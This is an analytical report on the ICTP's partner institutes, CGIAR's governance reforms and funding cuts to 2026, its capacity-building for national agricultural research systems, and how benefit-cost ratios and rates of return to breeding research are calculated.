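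Another way to reduce scientists' isolation is to build institutes where they live, so that they have colleagues all year instead of for a month or two in Italy. Fernando Quevedo, a physicist from Guatemala who was then the ICTP's director, made regional centres a top priority in about 2009, arguing that they would reach people who could not get to Trieste.

These became the partner institutes, which follow the ICTP's model and get most of their money from their hosts. The ICTP is a category 1 institute, while the partners are category 2, which means that a member state runs and pays for them under UNESCO's auspices. In 2014 there were five, at different stages. The table combines what Physics Today reported then with what Perez and colleagues found ten years later.

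| Place | Stage in 2014 | Host and known funder | Agreement with the ICTP in December 2023 | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, Brazil | open since 2012 | São Paulo State University; the state's research foundation, FAPESP | yes | strong research, regional events, its own associates |
| Kigali, Rwanda | getting started | University of Rwanda | yes | teaching and meetings, with administrative problems |
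| Beijing, China | getting started | University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | no | research, without the ICTP or centres in other countries |
| Chiapas, Mexico | open | Autonomous University of Chiapas; the national science agency, CONACYT | no | very little |
| Izmir, Turkey | opened in May | Izmir Institute of Technology | no longer listed | unclear |

Budgets and staff numbers would allow a fairer comparison. The evaluators based their verdicts largely on interviews, many with people in Trieste, who could be expected to think well of institutes that work with Trieste.

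São Paulo is the clear success. In 2013, its second year, it held 15 workshops, meetings and summer schools, and everyone the evaluators asked thought it had met its goals. ICTP staff counted two successes among the four institutes still on the list. The second is presumably Kigali, the only other institute with an agreement, although its administrative troubles make it a qualified success. Kigali's modest initial plan in 2014 was to send students to the diploma course in Trieste and to the University of Rwanda's master's programmes in medical physics and high-performance computing.

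Beijing's institute works without the ICTP, and by the end of 2023 no agreement allowed the ICTP to ask it to do otherwise. China has its own money and physicists, so the ICTP could have withheld little from it. The institute may still be good at physics, and its planners expected it to train many of the 200 graduate students from developing countries that the host university admitted each year. But a regional centre also needs scientists from neighbouring countries who want to come. Reinabelle Reyes, a diploma graduate working in Manila, told Physics Today in 2014 that many Filipinos thought of China as a political bully.

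The Mexican institute was meant to have a more useful role. It was going to help create a doctoral programme for students from Central America and the Caribbean, where universities did not offer doctorates in physics or mathematics. CONACYT gave it $200,000, and it hosted four scientific meetings in 2013, but ICTP staff told the evaluators that it never became active enough to matter.

The Turkish institute was going to work on energy, advanced materials and biology. By 2024 it was no longer on the list of partners that Perez and colleagues gave, and the ICTP also names only the other four in its 2025 plan. The reason is unclear.

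An institute can have UNESCO's category 2 status without being a partner of the ICTP. Vietnam has two category 2 centres, one for mathematics and one for physics, both under the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology. Neither is on the ICTP's list of partner institutes. UNESCO's Executive Board has extended their category 2 status for another eight years, to 2034, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. The director of the mathematics centre says it has signed an agreement with the ICTP to allow scholarly exchanges. The site reports no such agreement for the physics centre, only a general hope of more co-operation.

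The mathematics centre still does much of what a partner institute should. Between 2020 and 2025 it held 15 international schools for more than 500 participants, and 13 conferences. Judged by activity alone, it has done better than the partner institute in Mexico.

The ICTP also works abroad through affiliated centres and research networks, which cost less than partner institutes. Affiliated centres are university departments that one of the ICTP's research sections has chosen, and they host summer schools and help to recruit associates. Research networks link scientists in several countries and receive only travel money. But a meeting abroad takes more staff time than one in Trieste, and the ICTP had only 47 research staff in 2024. Most of its work still happens in Italy, despite its attempt to bring that work to scientists abroad. Activities in other countries made up 17% of the total in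 2013 and 15% in 2023.

### What the host has to supply

ICTP staff told Perez and colleagues that a partner institute's results depend largely on the host institution's capacity and commitment. This explanation fits the cases, though it could also be an excuse. São Paulo already had physicists, and it has a funder whose ordinary business is paying for research. Quevedo said the institute there "has the luxury to focus on fundamental topics" because of Brazil's tradition of physics education and its growing industry.

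A replica also needs a host that can handle routine administration, such as hiring foreigners and paying visitors on time, and a nearby university that can award degrees. The ICTP cannot award degrees itself, so it relies on universities in Italy.

The host must also be willing to spend money on other countries' scientists. Italy has done this for sixty years, and São Paulo does it through its own associates scheme. A government that wants a good national institute has no particular reason to fund foreign scientists, and its partners abroad can do little to change that once the institute is open. Neil Turok, who founded a network of mathematics institutes in Africa, warned the ICTP in 2014 that international partners "have to be aware that they are not in charge".

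The countries that can supply all this are mostly those where scientists are least isolated. Rwanda needs an institute more than Brazil does, but is less able to pay for one or run it. The partner model expects the host to find the money, so it is weakest where the isolation that concerned Salam is worst. Perez and colleagues thought it unclear whether the ICTP or UNESCO had any plan for keeping such institutes going.

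In its 2025 plan, the ICTP argues that it would be "nearly impossible" to recreate the conditions that produced the centre, and far more sensible to expand the existing one. It has an interest in saying so, since it requests a core budget at least 25% larger in the same plan. The request is understandable, because its income was €46.5 million for 2012–13 and €46.4 million for 2022–23, before adjusting for inflation. But more money for Trieste would mainly pay for more visits, and nobody has yet tested whether visits keep scientists in their home countries.

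## How CGIAR has been governed and funded since 1971

Unlike the ICTP, which gets most of its core budget from one government, CGIAR has always had many donors. It was originally called the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, and its founders intended it to be a consultative body. For most of its history, nobody had the authority to direct its centres.

### Independent centres and an informal group of donors

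The first centres predate CGIAR. SAIFood's *CGIAR From Philanthropy to Global Collaboration*, a short history on a Canadian blog, begins in 1943, when the Rockefeller Foundation opened an office in Mexico to work on low crop yields. The office later became CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations helped to create IRRI, the International Rice Research Institute, in the Philippines. Centres in Nigeria and Colombia followed, and together the centres needed more money than the two foundations could provide. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted a meeting about the shortfall in Bellagio, Italy, in 1969, and CGIAR began in 1971 with the support of the World Bank and two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme.

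The founders did not set up a new international organisation. CGIAR had no treaty, no legal personality and no members who owed it dues. Each centre was a separate legal body with its own board, its own director and an agreement with its host country. The donors met under a chairman from the World Bank, which also supplied the secretariat, and they decided things by consensus. A Technical Advisory Committee of scientists reviewed the centres and recommended priorities. (Its first chairman was the Australian economist Sir John Crawford, after whom the Crawford Fund is named.)

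Each donor then chose which centres to fund and how much to give, which made it easy to join. A government that cared about rice in Asia could fund IRRI without paying for cattle research in Africa, and its aid minister could show voters what the money had bought. Donors didn't have to negotiate a scale of contributions, and one that disliked a centre could decline to fund it without holding up the others. But the committee could only advise, and nobody could move money from a popular centre to a neglected one.

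For about two decades the World Bank made up for some of this by acting as donor of last resort, filling gaps the other donors had left. In the mid-1990s it moved to matching what other donors gave. Suppose two centres need $10 million each, donors give them $9 million and $5 million, and the Bank has $6 million to spend. If it fills gaps, both centres end up with $10 million, but if it matches in proportion, the first ends up with about $12.9 million and the second with about $7.1 million. The change meant that the Bank's money reinforced the donors' preferences instead of correcting for them.

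### From general support to projects

Donors to CGIAR's centres can restrict their funding to a particular project or leave it unrestricted, so that the centre decides how to spend it. Most of the centres' funding was unrestricted in the 1970s and 1980s. Donors were restricting more than a third of it by the early 1990s and more than half by the early 2000s.

The unrestricted share is probably much smaller now. According to the Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), only about a third of CGIAR's funds go to the network as a whole or to its established programmes, and even some of that is restricted. In its 2026 budget, CGIAR (2025) expected $201.7 million in new contributions to its common pool, of which donors had earmarked 46% for particular programmes and other uses. That left $104.1 million for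 the whole research portfolio.

The same budget gives a rough idea of how much money goes around the pool. CGIAR charges 2% on money that donors give directly to centres and projects, and it expected to collect $9.7 million from the charge in 2026. If the charge applies to all such money, donors were planning to give about $485 million outside the pool, for a total of nearly $690 million. The $104.1 million is about 15% of that. (A donor can also give a centre money without tying it to a project, so the true unrestricted share is higher than 15%, but it is hard to say by how much.)

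Restricted funding suits plant breeding poorly because breeding takes so long. A new variety may need ten years to get from the first cross to a farmer's field, but a project grant often lasts about three, so the programme has to win three renewals. If each renewal has an 80% chance, the programme has only about a 50% chance of reaching the end (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This gives breeders a reason to choose work that will show results before the next application.

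Donors also free-ride on one another. A donor that pays for a three-year project on drought-tolerant maize uses fields, laboratories and senior breeders that other donors' general support has maintained. It gets a project with its name on it and most of the benefit of the shared facilities. Every donor has this incentive, so general support shrinks, and the centres have to use short-term grants to maintain facilities they need for much longer.

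IFPRI, the network's centre for food policy research, fits this account. Its review of 2024, published by CGIAR, said that the "lack of flexible funding" made research seriously hard to finance, but its project revenue rose by $11 million that year, to $121 million. Donors were willing to pay for IFPRI's work, and might well have given less if they had not been able to choose the projects. The Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund want every donor to give at least 75% of its regular contribution as general support, and argue that flexible money is also better value. Both groups campaign for agricultural research funding, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and they don't explain what would persuade a minister to give up choosing projects.

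### A consortium, a fund and a System Organisation

By 2008 donors were complaining that the centres had overlapping mandates and competed for the same grants. The reform of 2008–2011 was meant to fix these problems by separating those who paid for research from those who did it. Donors paid into a common CGIAR Fund run by a council, and the centres formed a Consortium with its own board and an office in Montpellier, France. The Fund was to finance large research programmes carried out jointly by several centres, and these ran from 2011 to 2021.

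Formally, this moved the choice of research from single donors and centre boards to the two new bodies. The centres had good reason to be wary, because they remained legally responsible for their staff and debts while others decided which programmes got the pooled money. In practice, donors kept most of their old freedom to choose what they funded. The Fund had three "windows". Money in Window 1 was for the whole system, and CGIAR describes it as unrestricted. But a donor could instead pick a programme through Window 2, pick a centre through Window 3, or bypass the Fund with a direct grant.

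Under the previous reform, the Consortium's board and the Fund's council both claimed to direct the system, and a centre could have to answer to both. The 2016 reform addressed this by replacing them with a single legal body, the CGIAR System Organisation. A System Council of funders and developing countries approved the strategy and the use of pooled money, and a board drawn mostly from the centres managed the rest. The centres had worried that the funders would end up in control. Having seats on the board partly addressed this concern, and the centres kept their own legal status and fundraising.

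Membership of the System Council still roughly reflects who funds CGIAR. CGIAR's *SC24 Chair's Summary* (2026) records that 24 voting members were represented at the council's June 2026 meeting. Five were regional groups, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and most of the others were rich countries, development banks and the Gates Foundation. CGIAR appointed a World Bank director to chair the council from January 2026, so a Bank official still presides, as in 1971.

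### One CGIAR

The next reform, One CGIAR, began in 2019 and was much more ambitious. Its sponsors thought the centres were still too separate to deal with problems like climate change, which cut across crops and regions. In its transition plan, CGIAR (2020) cited "a fragmentation that has begun to hold us back" and proposed a single mission, unified governance and management, and more pooled funding.

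The centres were legally independent, so a central board had no power to instruct them. The reformers therefore put all seven members of the central System Board on the boards of 12 centres as well. With these members in common, the boards would presumably come to agree, and nobody would have to merge the centres or renegotiate with their hosts.

*CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), by Morrow Sodali, a consulting firm that CGIAR hired, concluded that the reform had not achieved its aims. Seven people each sat on 12 boards as well as the central board, and it found them too stretched to govern the system. The centres' own boards had also suffered. The roles of the System Board and System Council overlapped, and much the same complaint had led to the 2016 reform.

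The reviewers surveyed 145 people, including funders, host countries, board members and staff, and interviewed 64. They scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that the arrangement was fit for purpose averaged −0.34, the second-lowest score. That average is only mildly negative, but it could hide a sharp split, for example between funders who liked the reform and centres that didn't. The statement that the parties were aligned on strategy averaged 0.53, so people mostly accepted the common goals but disliked the arrangement for pursuing them.

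Many in the centres believed that funders, mainly from rich countries, had imposed the reform from above. The assembly in which the centres could have objected together had been inactive for four years. Host countries, which contribute resources and make it possible for the centres to operate, also felt that nobody had properly consulted them. A host government that had signed an agreement with a centre that had its own board might reasonably ask who would run the centre after the reform.

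Morrow Sodali also found that the reformers had relied mainly on money to bring the centres together, and that the pool had grown more slowly than expected. This was probably the most serious failure, because the prospect of much more money from the pool gave centres a reason to accept central direction. Without that increase, they were being asked to give up independence for very little in return.

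CGIAR responded quickly, approving new arrangements in December 2023. According to CGIAR's *SC20 Chairs Summary* (2024), the System Council expected to appoint an Integrated Partnership Board in July 2024. In its research plan for 2025–2030, CGIAR (2024) also distinguished more clearly between pooled funds and other funds. Responsibility for pooled funds runs from the executive managing director through the chief scientist and programme directors to the centres. The centres can still raise, approve and spend other funds on their own. They are supposed to bring the work supported by those funds gradually into line with the common programmes, but the plan relies on persuasion to achieve this.

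### The cuts of 2025 and the new board

In early 2025 the United States government froze foreign aid and then ended most of the programmes of USAID, its aid agency, which had long been one of CGIAR's largest donors. CGIAR's pooled budget fell sharply in the same period. The table shows the budgets for the three years in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions expected | 308 | 300.6 | 201.7 |
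| Total available, cautious forecast | 383 | 344 | 221.1 |
| Total available, best case | 395 | 442 | 233.5 |
| Estimated spending | – | 264.4 | – |

For 2024, CGIAR had counted on $65 million left over from earlier years, so that year's total is much higher than the contributions (CGIAR, 2024). For 2025, it thought it might have as much as $442 million, but by December it estimated that it would spend $264.4 million. It plans for new contributions to fall by about a third from 2025 to 2026. These totals do not show the American share separately, and they leave out grants that the United States made directly to centres, so they are a poor guide to how much American funding CGIAR lost.

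CGIAR's research programmes were to get $177 million, 19% less than the roughly $219.6 million they spent in 2025. Central costs were to fall much less, from about $44.8 million spent in 2025 to $44.1 million, partly because they include $9.3 million for independent advice and evaluation and a $4 million AI project that Google is paying for. CGIAR's management says it reduced central costs where it could, and the new figure is below the $54.8 million budgeted for 2025.

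Ismahane Elouafi (2026), the executive managing director, gave a more cheerful account in *EMD Update*. She reported that CGIAR had delivered 91% of its 2025 portfolio despite the shortfall, and that funding had increased in 2026. The programmes spent only about 76% of their original 2025 budget, so either they became much more efficient or she was measuring against a reduced plan. Funding in 2026 would have to exceed the cautious forecast by $43 million just to match what CGIAR spent in 2025. Switzerland made a new commitment of $15.5 million for 2025, and Norway one of 264 million kroner for 2026–2028, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025).

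The United States kept its place on the System Council, and its delegates attended as a voting member in June 2026.

As funding fell, the centres' general assembly proposed that the chairs of the centre boards hold a majority of the votes on CGIAR's central board (*Communiqué from the General Assembly of Centers*, 2025). It argued that this would strengthen oversight, cut the cost of doing business between the boards and reduce conflicts between members' legal duties. Roel Merckx, who chaired the board of the centre for tropical agriculture in Nigeria, signed the proposal in November. In January he became chair of the board that the proposal would replace (CGIAR, *Integrated Partnership Board Chair elected*).

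The centres got most of what they wanted. CGIAR (2026) announced that the new CGIAR Board took office on 15 June 2026 with 12 centre chairs and six independent members. CGIAR has since appointed a board chair. The board now appoints its own independent members, which the System Council used to do. The centres' assembly dissolved itself because the chairs of its member centres now sat on the board.

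One CGIAR had put central board members on the centres' boards, while the new arrangement puts the centres' chairs on the central board. Each chair has two boards to attend instead of 13, but the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The chair of a rice institute, for example, owes loyalty to that institute while helping to govern a system in which rice research competes with potato research. The System Council said that it expects the chairs to act in the shared interest, and the board has been drafting a policy on conflicting objectives. The funders also keep the strongest check, because the council approves the pooled budget.

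The paper that CGIAR (2026) prepared for the vote lists the governing bodies' mandates and accountability among the matters still to settle. CIFOR-ICRAF, the forestry centre now called the Landscape Alliance, had not yet taken up its seat in June, and the council urged it to do so. The outgoing board had warned the council of "reform fatigue" in a report published by CGIAR.

### Central control or autonomous centres

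Supporters of central control point out that somebody has to choose between crops. The director of a potato institute will not recommend closing the potato programme to pay for cassava, however good the evidence, and neither will donors who each fund a favourite centre. A central body can at least compare the crops. Some work is also too large for one centre. The System Council's chair says no centre could alone sequence the DNA of the 700,000 samples in the genebanks and use AI to search it for useful traits. Shared services can also work. Morrow Sodali found that the common audit committee was overloaded but a real improvement, and statements about it were among the highest-scoring in the survey. Donors also want one set of accounts and somebody to answer for the results, which is hard to arrange with a dozen separate boards.

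The case for autonomy is that the centres are closer than a head office to farmers and the scientists who work with them. The Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund think repeated reorganisation has made centres answer more to distant officials and less to farmers and their own boards. They describe the governance as "top-heavy, expensive, complicated", and say the millions of dollars spent on restructuring produced little collaboration because funding still rewards competition. They also criticise CGIAR for trying to do everything. Its current strategy has eight science programmes, a programme for scaling up results, four "accelerators" and five impact areas. The two organisations would replace the headquarters with a small team spread across the centres, which would allocate common funds, set standards for data and seeds, and coordinate a few shared priorities.

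The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The advocates of autonomy would keep a central body for some purposes, and would even consider merging centres with budgets under $50 million. The Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural research for a more food secure world* (2026) quotes with approval Elouafi's statement that she wants CGIAR to be "smaller in bureaucracy, larger in ambition". Both sides want much more unrestricted money, and mainly disagree about whether a central body or the centres should decide how to spend it.

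Excluding the evaluators, the Google project and a small set of special projects, CGIAR's central organisation costs about $30 million a year, or roughly 4% of the estimated total for 2026. Abolishing it would make up less than a third of the planned fall in pooled contributions. The stronger complaint against the central organisation is about the time that scientists and directors in the centres spend on meetings and reports, which its budget does not include.

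It is also unclear from the historical record whether autonomous centres or central control works better. IRRI and CIMMYT did their most famous work as autonomous institutes, but they began it in the 1940s to 1960s, before CGIAR existed, with long-term support from two foundations. One CGIAR tried central control while most funding still bypassed the central body, so it didn't fairly test what such a body could do with fully pooled funding. In both cases, how donors paid probably mattered more than who sat on the board, and the 2026 reform has left funding arrangements mostly unchanged.

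## What CGIAR built in national agricultural research systems

CGIAR's centres breed crops, but each country decides whether to approve a new variety for its farmers, and relies on its national agricultural research system (NARS) to do so. A NARS consists of the public institutes, universities and other bodies that do agricultural research. A centre can help a NARS by giving it a finished wheat variety or by equipping its breeders to produce the next one. The second kind of help matters more over time, because wheat rust fungi evolve and resistant varieties often lose their resistance. A country that has only received the variety then has to wait for someone else to replace it.

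### From a cross in Mexico to a field in Bangladesh

Wheat breeding is an example of how the work is divided. Breeders at CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, begin by crossing two parents, perhaps a high-yielding one and a rust-resistant one. The offspring differ from one another, so the breeders grow them for several generations, discarding most, until the remaining lines breed true. They get two generations a year by growing a winter crop in the north-western desert and a summer crop in the highlands.

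CIMMYT then sends the best lines abroad as an "international nursery", a set of seed packets containing perhaps 50 lines, which goes to co-operating breeders in many countries. Each breeder plants the set beside a good local variety and reports the results to Mexico. CIMMYT learns which lines cope with heat in South Asia or a new rust in East Africa, and chooses the next parents accordingly. The national breeders may keep any lines they like.

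A national breeder can test an imported line in official trials for a few seasons and release it unchanged, which takes trial plots and someone to run them. If the nursery contains plants that still vary genetically, she can select those that do best locally. She can also cross an imported line with a local wheat and start the whole breeding cycle at home, but that takes staff and money for about ten years.

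Bangladesh's wheat harvest rose from 89,000 tonnes in 1972–73 to 1.1 million tonnes in 1980–81. The CGIAR Technical Advisory Committee's *Training in the CGIAR System* (1986) gives some of the credit to researchers who had taken courses at CIMMYT between 1969 and 1972, and names three of them. But the starting point was low because the country had just been through a war, and much of the new wheat was Sonalika, a variety that Indian breeders had selected from CIMMYT material. Kanchan, released in 1983, is better evidence that Bangladesh had acquired some ability to breed wheat, because the country's own breeders selected it from an Indian cross.

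### Counting trainees

IRRI in the Philippines ran the first course at a CGIAR centre, on growing rice, in 1962. By the mid-1980s, the Technical Advisory Committee counted more than 19,300 trainees from developing countries.

| | Short or group training | Individual or long-term training |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004 | about 6,000 a year | about 870 a year |
| 2013–2015 | about 840,000 a year | about 2,400 a year |

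The earlier figures come from *Evaluation and Impact of Training in the CGIAR* (Stern, de Vaccaro and Lynam, 2006), and the later ones from *Evaluation of Capacity Development Activities of CGIAR* (Palenberg, Rauniyar and Thangata, 2017). CGIAR commissioned both studies. The first column shows an increase of about 140 times, but this does not mean that the centres were training 140 times as many scientists.

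Farmers account for most of the increase. In 2015, one programme on fish farming in Bangladesh supplied about 92% of the nearly 140,000 short-term trainees that CGIAR's livestock and fish programme reported. Another programme planned to train a million people in 2014 and reported 358,867. Palenberg and colleagues doubted that CGIAR had trained all these people directly, and suspected that more than one programme had counted some of them. They thought that long-term training had stayed roughly level for a decade. The apparent rise in the second column may come from counting doctoral students again in each year of their studies.

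By 2003, farmers had begun to add to the number of recorded trainees. One set of CIMMYT records for that year listed 1,918 participants in courses for staff of national systems, while another, which included farming families, listed 9,600. The World Bank had just begun to base a small part of its grant to each centre partly on the number of trainee-days, and Stern and colleagues suspected that this encouraged some of the generous counting. By that measure, 100 farmers at a one-day event counted the same as one breeder on a 100-day course, although only the breeder was likely to produce a new variety.

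Long courses for scientists became rarer. The share of degree students at the centres who stayed for more than two years fell from 52% in 1990–92 to 36% in 1999–2004, though the early records have large gaps. By then, most donor money was tied to projects, and a two- or three-year project is too short for a doctorate.

### What the trainees did afterwards

Stern and colleagues visited seven countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America and found that many of the people leading national agricultural research had trained at a CGIAR centre. This is encouraging, but employers tended to send people they already considered promising, some of whom would have risen to the top anyway.

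In a survey reported by CIMMYT (2006), 28 research leaders from 19 maize and wheat research organisations in developing countries said that CIMMYT's training courses had helped their institutions, especially in starting new areas of research. According to the study's summary, published by CIMMYT, the evidence "establishes the existence of impact but does not support conclusions about its extent".

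In a survey of former trainees for the 2017 evaluation, most of the 928 respondents who had done academic work at a centre were very satisfied and felt more confident as researchers. But few said that the work had led to promotion, higher pay, more publications or new research money at home, which surprised the evaluators. Timing may partly explain this, since the evaluation covered 2011–2016 and about a fifth of the respondents were still studying. Only 21% of recipients answered the questionnaire, and the evaluators expected satisfied people to be more likely to reply, so the negative answers are probably more reliable than the positive ones.

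Palenberg and colleagues concluded that there was good evidence that individuals benefited, but little evidence that this made organisations stronger. The OECD had found the same gap in aid generally. In agricultural research, one reason is that trainees often went home to institutes that could not use their skills. Stern and colleagues found that trainees' satisfaction depended most on whether they got to apply what they had learned, and that many did not. Stern and colleagues wanted centres to accept candidates only if they would have a suitable post and working facilities afterwards.

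Many trainees also left their institutes after returning. In a commentary printed with the 2006 study, CGIAR's Science Council suggested that much of the benefit might therefore go to the trainees themselves, through better pay and prospects. It added that a country may still gain when a breeder leaves a public institute for a university or seed company in the same country. This is a fair point, but checking it requires knowing where trainees went, and the centres mostly kept no record.

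### ISNAR, the centre for national systems

One CGIAR centre, the International Service for National Agricultural Research (ISNAR), worked on whole national research systems rather than on a particular crop. CGIAR set it up in The Hague at the end of the 1970s. It advised governments on organising and managing research, trained people, and studied how research institutes work.

A typical task was helping ministries set priorities, for example when one had requests for twelve research programmes and money for three. ISNAR taught methods for doing this, including to associations of research institutes in eastern and southern Africa. According to *Research Policy and System Development Program*, an account of part of its work, ISNAR gradually moved from complex quantitative methods to simple scoring. Presumably a ministry with one economist was more likely to keep using a simple method after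 the advisers left.

By 2001 ISNAR was looking for a new direction. In its annual report, published by CGIAR, it complained that less than 7.5% of development aid went to agriculture and related projects. At its annual meeting in October 2003, CGIAR decided to merge ISNAR with IFPRI, the food policy centre, and to move ISNAR's work to Addis Ababa (Heidhues and Mule, 2007, *Report of the Center-Commissioned External Review*). ISNAR closed as an independent centre on 31 March 2004.

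Formally, CGIAR kept the function and moved it closer to the countries that most needed it. But the new division's main theme was research on how institutions change, and helping institutions perform better came second. Such research can be useful to everyone and suits a research centre, but it doesn't help a director in Lilongwe rewrite her promotion rules.

ISNAR may have been closed because it was not very good at its job, or because the job was impossible for an outside body, so the closure alone does not prove that CGIAR cared little about national systems. A review of 73 studies of capacity building in agricultural research, cited by Palenberg and colleagues, rated a 2004 assessment of ISNAR's impact among the three best. ISNAR was involved in ten of the 73 studies, more than any other CGIAR centre. But when Stern and colleagues asked for training data, ISNAR had none in a form they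 could analyse, although training had been one of its main activities.

In 2006 CGIAR's Science Council accepted that weaker national systems might be getting less of the training they needed, but said the centres were generally not the right bodies to provide all of it. A decade later, Palenberg and colleagues found no substantial discussion of capacity development in the minutes of the last eleven meetings of CGIAR's central board. The new research programmes had to spend at least 10% of their budgets on capacity development, but nobody had defined what counted. IFPRI, a CGIAR centre, also runs the Agricultural Science and Technology Indicators project, which measures research spending and staff country by country. CGIAR thus had some of the best information in the world on which systems were weak, but the evaluators found that it did not use this to decide whom to train.

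CGIAR's plan for 2025–2030 has a programme for "capacity sharing". CGIAR held listening sessions in 27 countries to prepare the plan, but more than 150 scientists from its own centres and the World Vegetable Center drafted it. National institutes could only comment on the draft.

### Strong partners and weak ones

CGIAR's nurseries matter less to countries with large research systems of their own. *Would Regional Agricultural Research Organizations Fill the Gap?* (Echeverria 2026) calls the systems in India and Brazil "mega NARS". India runs its own national network of wheat trials, and its breeders can use a line from Mexico as one more parent or ignore it. Embrapa, the research corporation that Brazil's government founded in 1973, helped to adapt soybeans to the tropical savanna. None of the CGIAR centres in Latin America worked on soybeans, so Brazil could not have relied on their nurseries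 for this.

Malawi, by contrast, released a groundnut in 1990, CG7, that came from ICRISAT, the centre for dryland crops. It became one of Malawi's main groundnut varieties, but the country's own contribution was mostly to test and approve it. This was a sensible use of a small staff. But if ICRISAT stopped breeding groundnuts, Malawi could go on growing CG7 and would struggle to replace it. Malawi also had to deal with several centres at once, each of which developed its own way of reaching farmers with its own crop, although many farmers grew several of these crops together.

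Stern and colleagues describe a progression that a national system may go through. At first its scientists attend courses, then they carry out work that a centre has designed, and eventually they plan research with the centre as colleagues. Thailand and Vietnam moved in this direction after 1990, but several African countries went backwards as governments cut research budgets under economic reform programmes, AIDS killed trained staff, and some countries had civil wars. Some national institutes and public universities came close to collapse.

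Training did not go mainly to the countries that had fallen behind. Between 1990 and 2004, Indians made up 47% of the individual trainees at ICRISAT, which is based in India. Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which all host or have hosted centres, supplied 45% of those from sub-Saharan Africa. Training of every kind fell sharply for some of the poorest countries. One cause was that researchers increasingly ran training within their own projects, so they trained people they already worked with.

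The Science Council defended this pattern by arguing that some countries with strong systems also have the largest numbers of poor people. An extra plant breeder in India may well help more poor farmers than one in Malawi, which could justify the choice if the aim is to reduce poverty. But to let more countries do their own research, CGIAR should have done nearly the opposite.

Handing training over to national bodies was also difficult. CIMMYT carefully prepared Egerton College in Kenya to run a course on crop production, with help from several donors. Demand for the course continued, but attendance kept falling because nobody would pay for participants to attend. Centres took back many of the courses they had handed over like this.

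### Do the centres weaken national institutes?

A harsher criticism is that the centres weaken national systems. A centre pays better than a ministry, so it can hire the ministry's best breeders. Money that a donor gives to a centre is no longer available for national institutes. And a finance minister who expects free breeding lines from a centre has an excuse to cut the country's own breeding programme.

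All three are plausible, but the evaluations provide little evidence for the first two. They found that trainees often left national institutes, but did not establish how many joined a CGIAR centre. Some evidence suggests that collaborating with CGIAR helped institutes raise money rather than diverting it from them. Many of the 125 scientific collaborators who answered the 2017 survey had raised new funds for their home institutions, and three-quarters of those gave the collaboration at least part of the credit. The sample was small, and it excluded institutes that did not collaborate with CGIAR and so might have lost money to it.

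A related worry, that the centres change what national institutes work on, has better support. Stern and colleagues warned that a poor institute might adopt a centre's priorities to gain access to its resources. They also criticised centres for using temporary project money to cover shortages in national institutes. An institute supported this way can look healthy during a project, then have no money to pay its field staff when the project ends.

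The usual defence of the centres is that a small country can't breed crops efficiently alone, which Echeverria calls the "small country problem". Suppose, for illustration, that a full breeding programme costs $1 million a year and earns farmers $5 per hectare of the crop. Testing a centre's lines costs $100,000 and earns them $4 per hectare, because the lines fit local conditions slightly less well. Doing its own breeding therefore costs a country an extra $900,000 and earns its farmers an extra $1 per hectare, so it is worthwhile only above 900,000 hectares. A country with 5 million hectares would gain an extra $5 million, while one with 100,000 hectares would gain only $100,000.

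The argument is sound provided that someone is breeding the crop for conditions like the small country's. The country would still need a competent testing programme, so the finance minister could not use the argument to justify closing the institute. The shared breeder could be a CGIAR centre, but neighbouring countries could also pool their efforts or work with Brazil or India. Echeverria, whose paper was part of his work for the Gates Foundation, a large CGIAR donor, cites successful regional alliances for beans in Africa and irrigated rice in Latin America. But outside donors set up or fully supported most regional research bodies, and some declined when the donors' priorities changed.

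National budgets are not making up the difference. Echeverria reports that public funding for agricultural research in the global South, both national and international, has mostly fallen in real terms, and that private companies now provide half or more of agricultural research funding worldwide. Companies have little reason to breed groundnuts for Malawi, because farmers there can save seed from one harvest and plant it the next year.

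## Returns to CGIAR research and how they are attributed

It is hard to estimate the economic value of a trained plant breeder but fairly easy to estimate that of a new crop variety. An economist can multiply the extra harvest by its price, subtract what farmers spent to get it, and compare the result with the cost of the breeding. CGIAR's supporters summarize decades of such calculations with the claim that each dollar spent on breeding has returned $10, a figure the Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund repeated in 2026.

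### What ten to one means

A benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is the value of a project's benefits divided by its cost, with both discounted to the same year. Discounting makes later money count for less. At 5% a year, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 cents now. A ratio above 1 means the project's benefits exceeded its cost.

Economists who study research have more often reported an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the discounted benefits equal the cost. If a government spends $1 on breeding and farmers gain 65 cents a year for the next 30 years, those gains are worth about $10 today at a 5% interest rate, so the benefit-cost ratio is about 10. The internal rate of return is about 65%.

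That looks like a savings account paying 65% a year, but the two are equivalent only if farmers can also reinvest their gains at 65%. The first year's 65 cents would then grow to about $1.3 million by year 30. The modified internal rate of return assumes instead that people reinvest at an ordinary rate *r*. If *r* is 5%, benefits worth $10 today grow to about $43 over 30 years, and the modified rate is the steady annual growth that turns $1 into $43. For a project of *T* years,

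MIRR = (1 + *r*) · BCR^(1/*T*) − 1 = 1.05 × 10^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 13%.

The internal rate also depends heavily on timing. If the farmers gained nothing until the sixth year, and then 91 cents a year for 25 years, the ratio would still be about 10 and the modified rate about 13%, but the internal rate would drop from 65% to about 27%.

Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, reject the internal rate of return for these reasons. They point out that if the roughly $4 billion of public money the United States spent on agricultural research in 2005 earned 50% a year for 35 years, it would be worth more than ten times projected world output in 2040. Zvi Griliches, who started this line of research, made the same objection in 1958 to a calculation that valued a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933.

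### The estimates behind the figure

Alston and colleagues tried to collect every published estimate of the returns to CGIAR research and found 363 in 115 studies. They converted as many as they could to benefit-cost ratios at a 5% discount rate. They dropped forecasts, because a variety is easier to judge once there is a record of how many farmers adopted it. This left 203 estimates from 78 studies. For comparison, they collected 577 estimates for developing countries' own public research.

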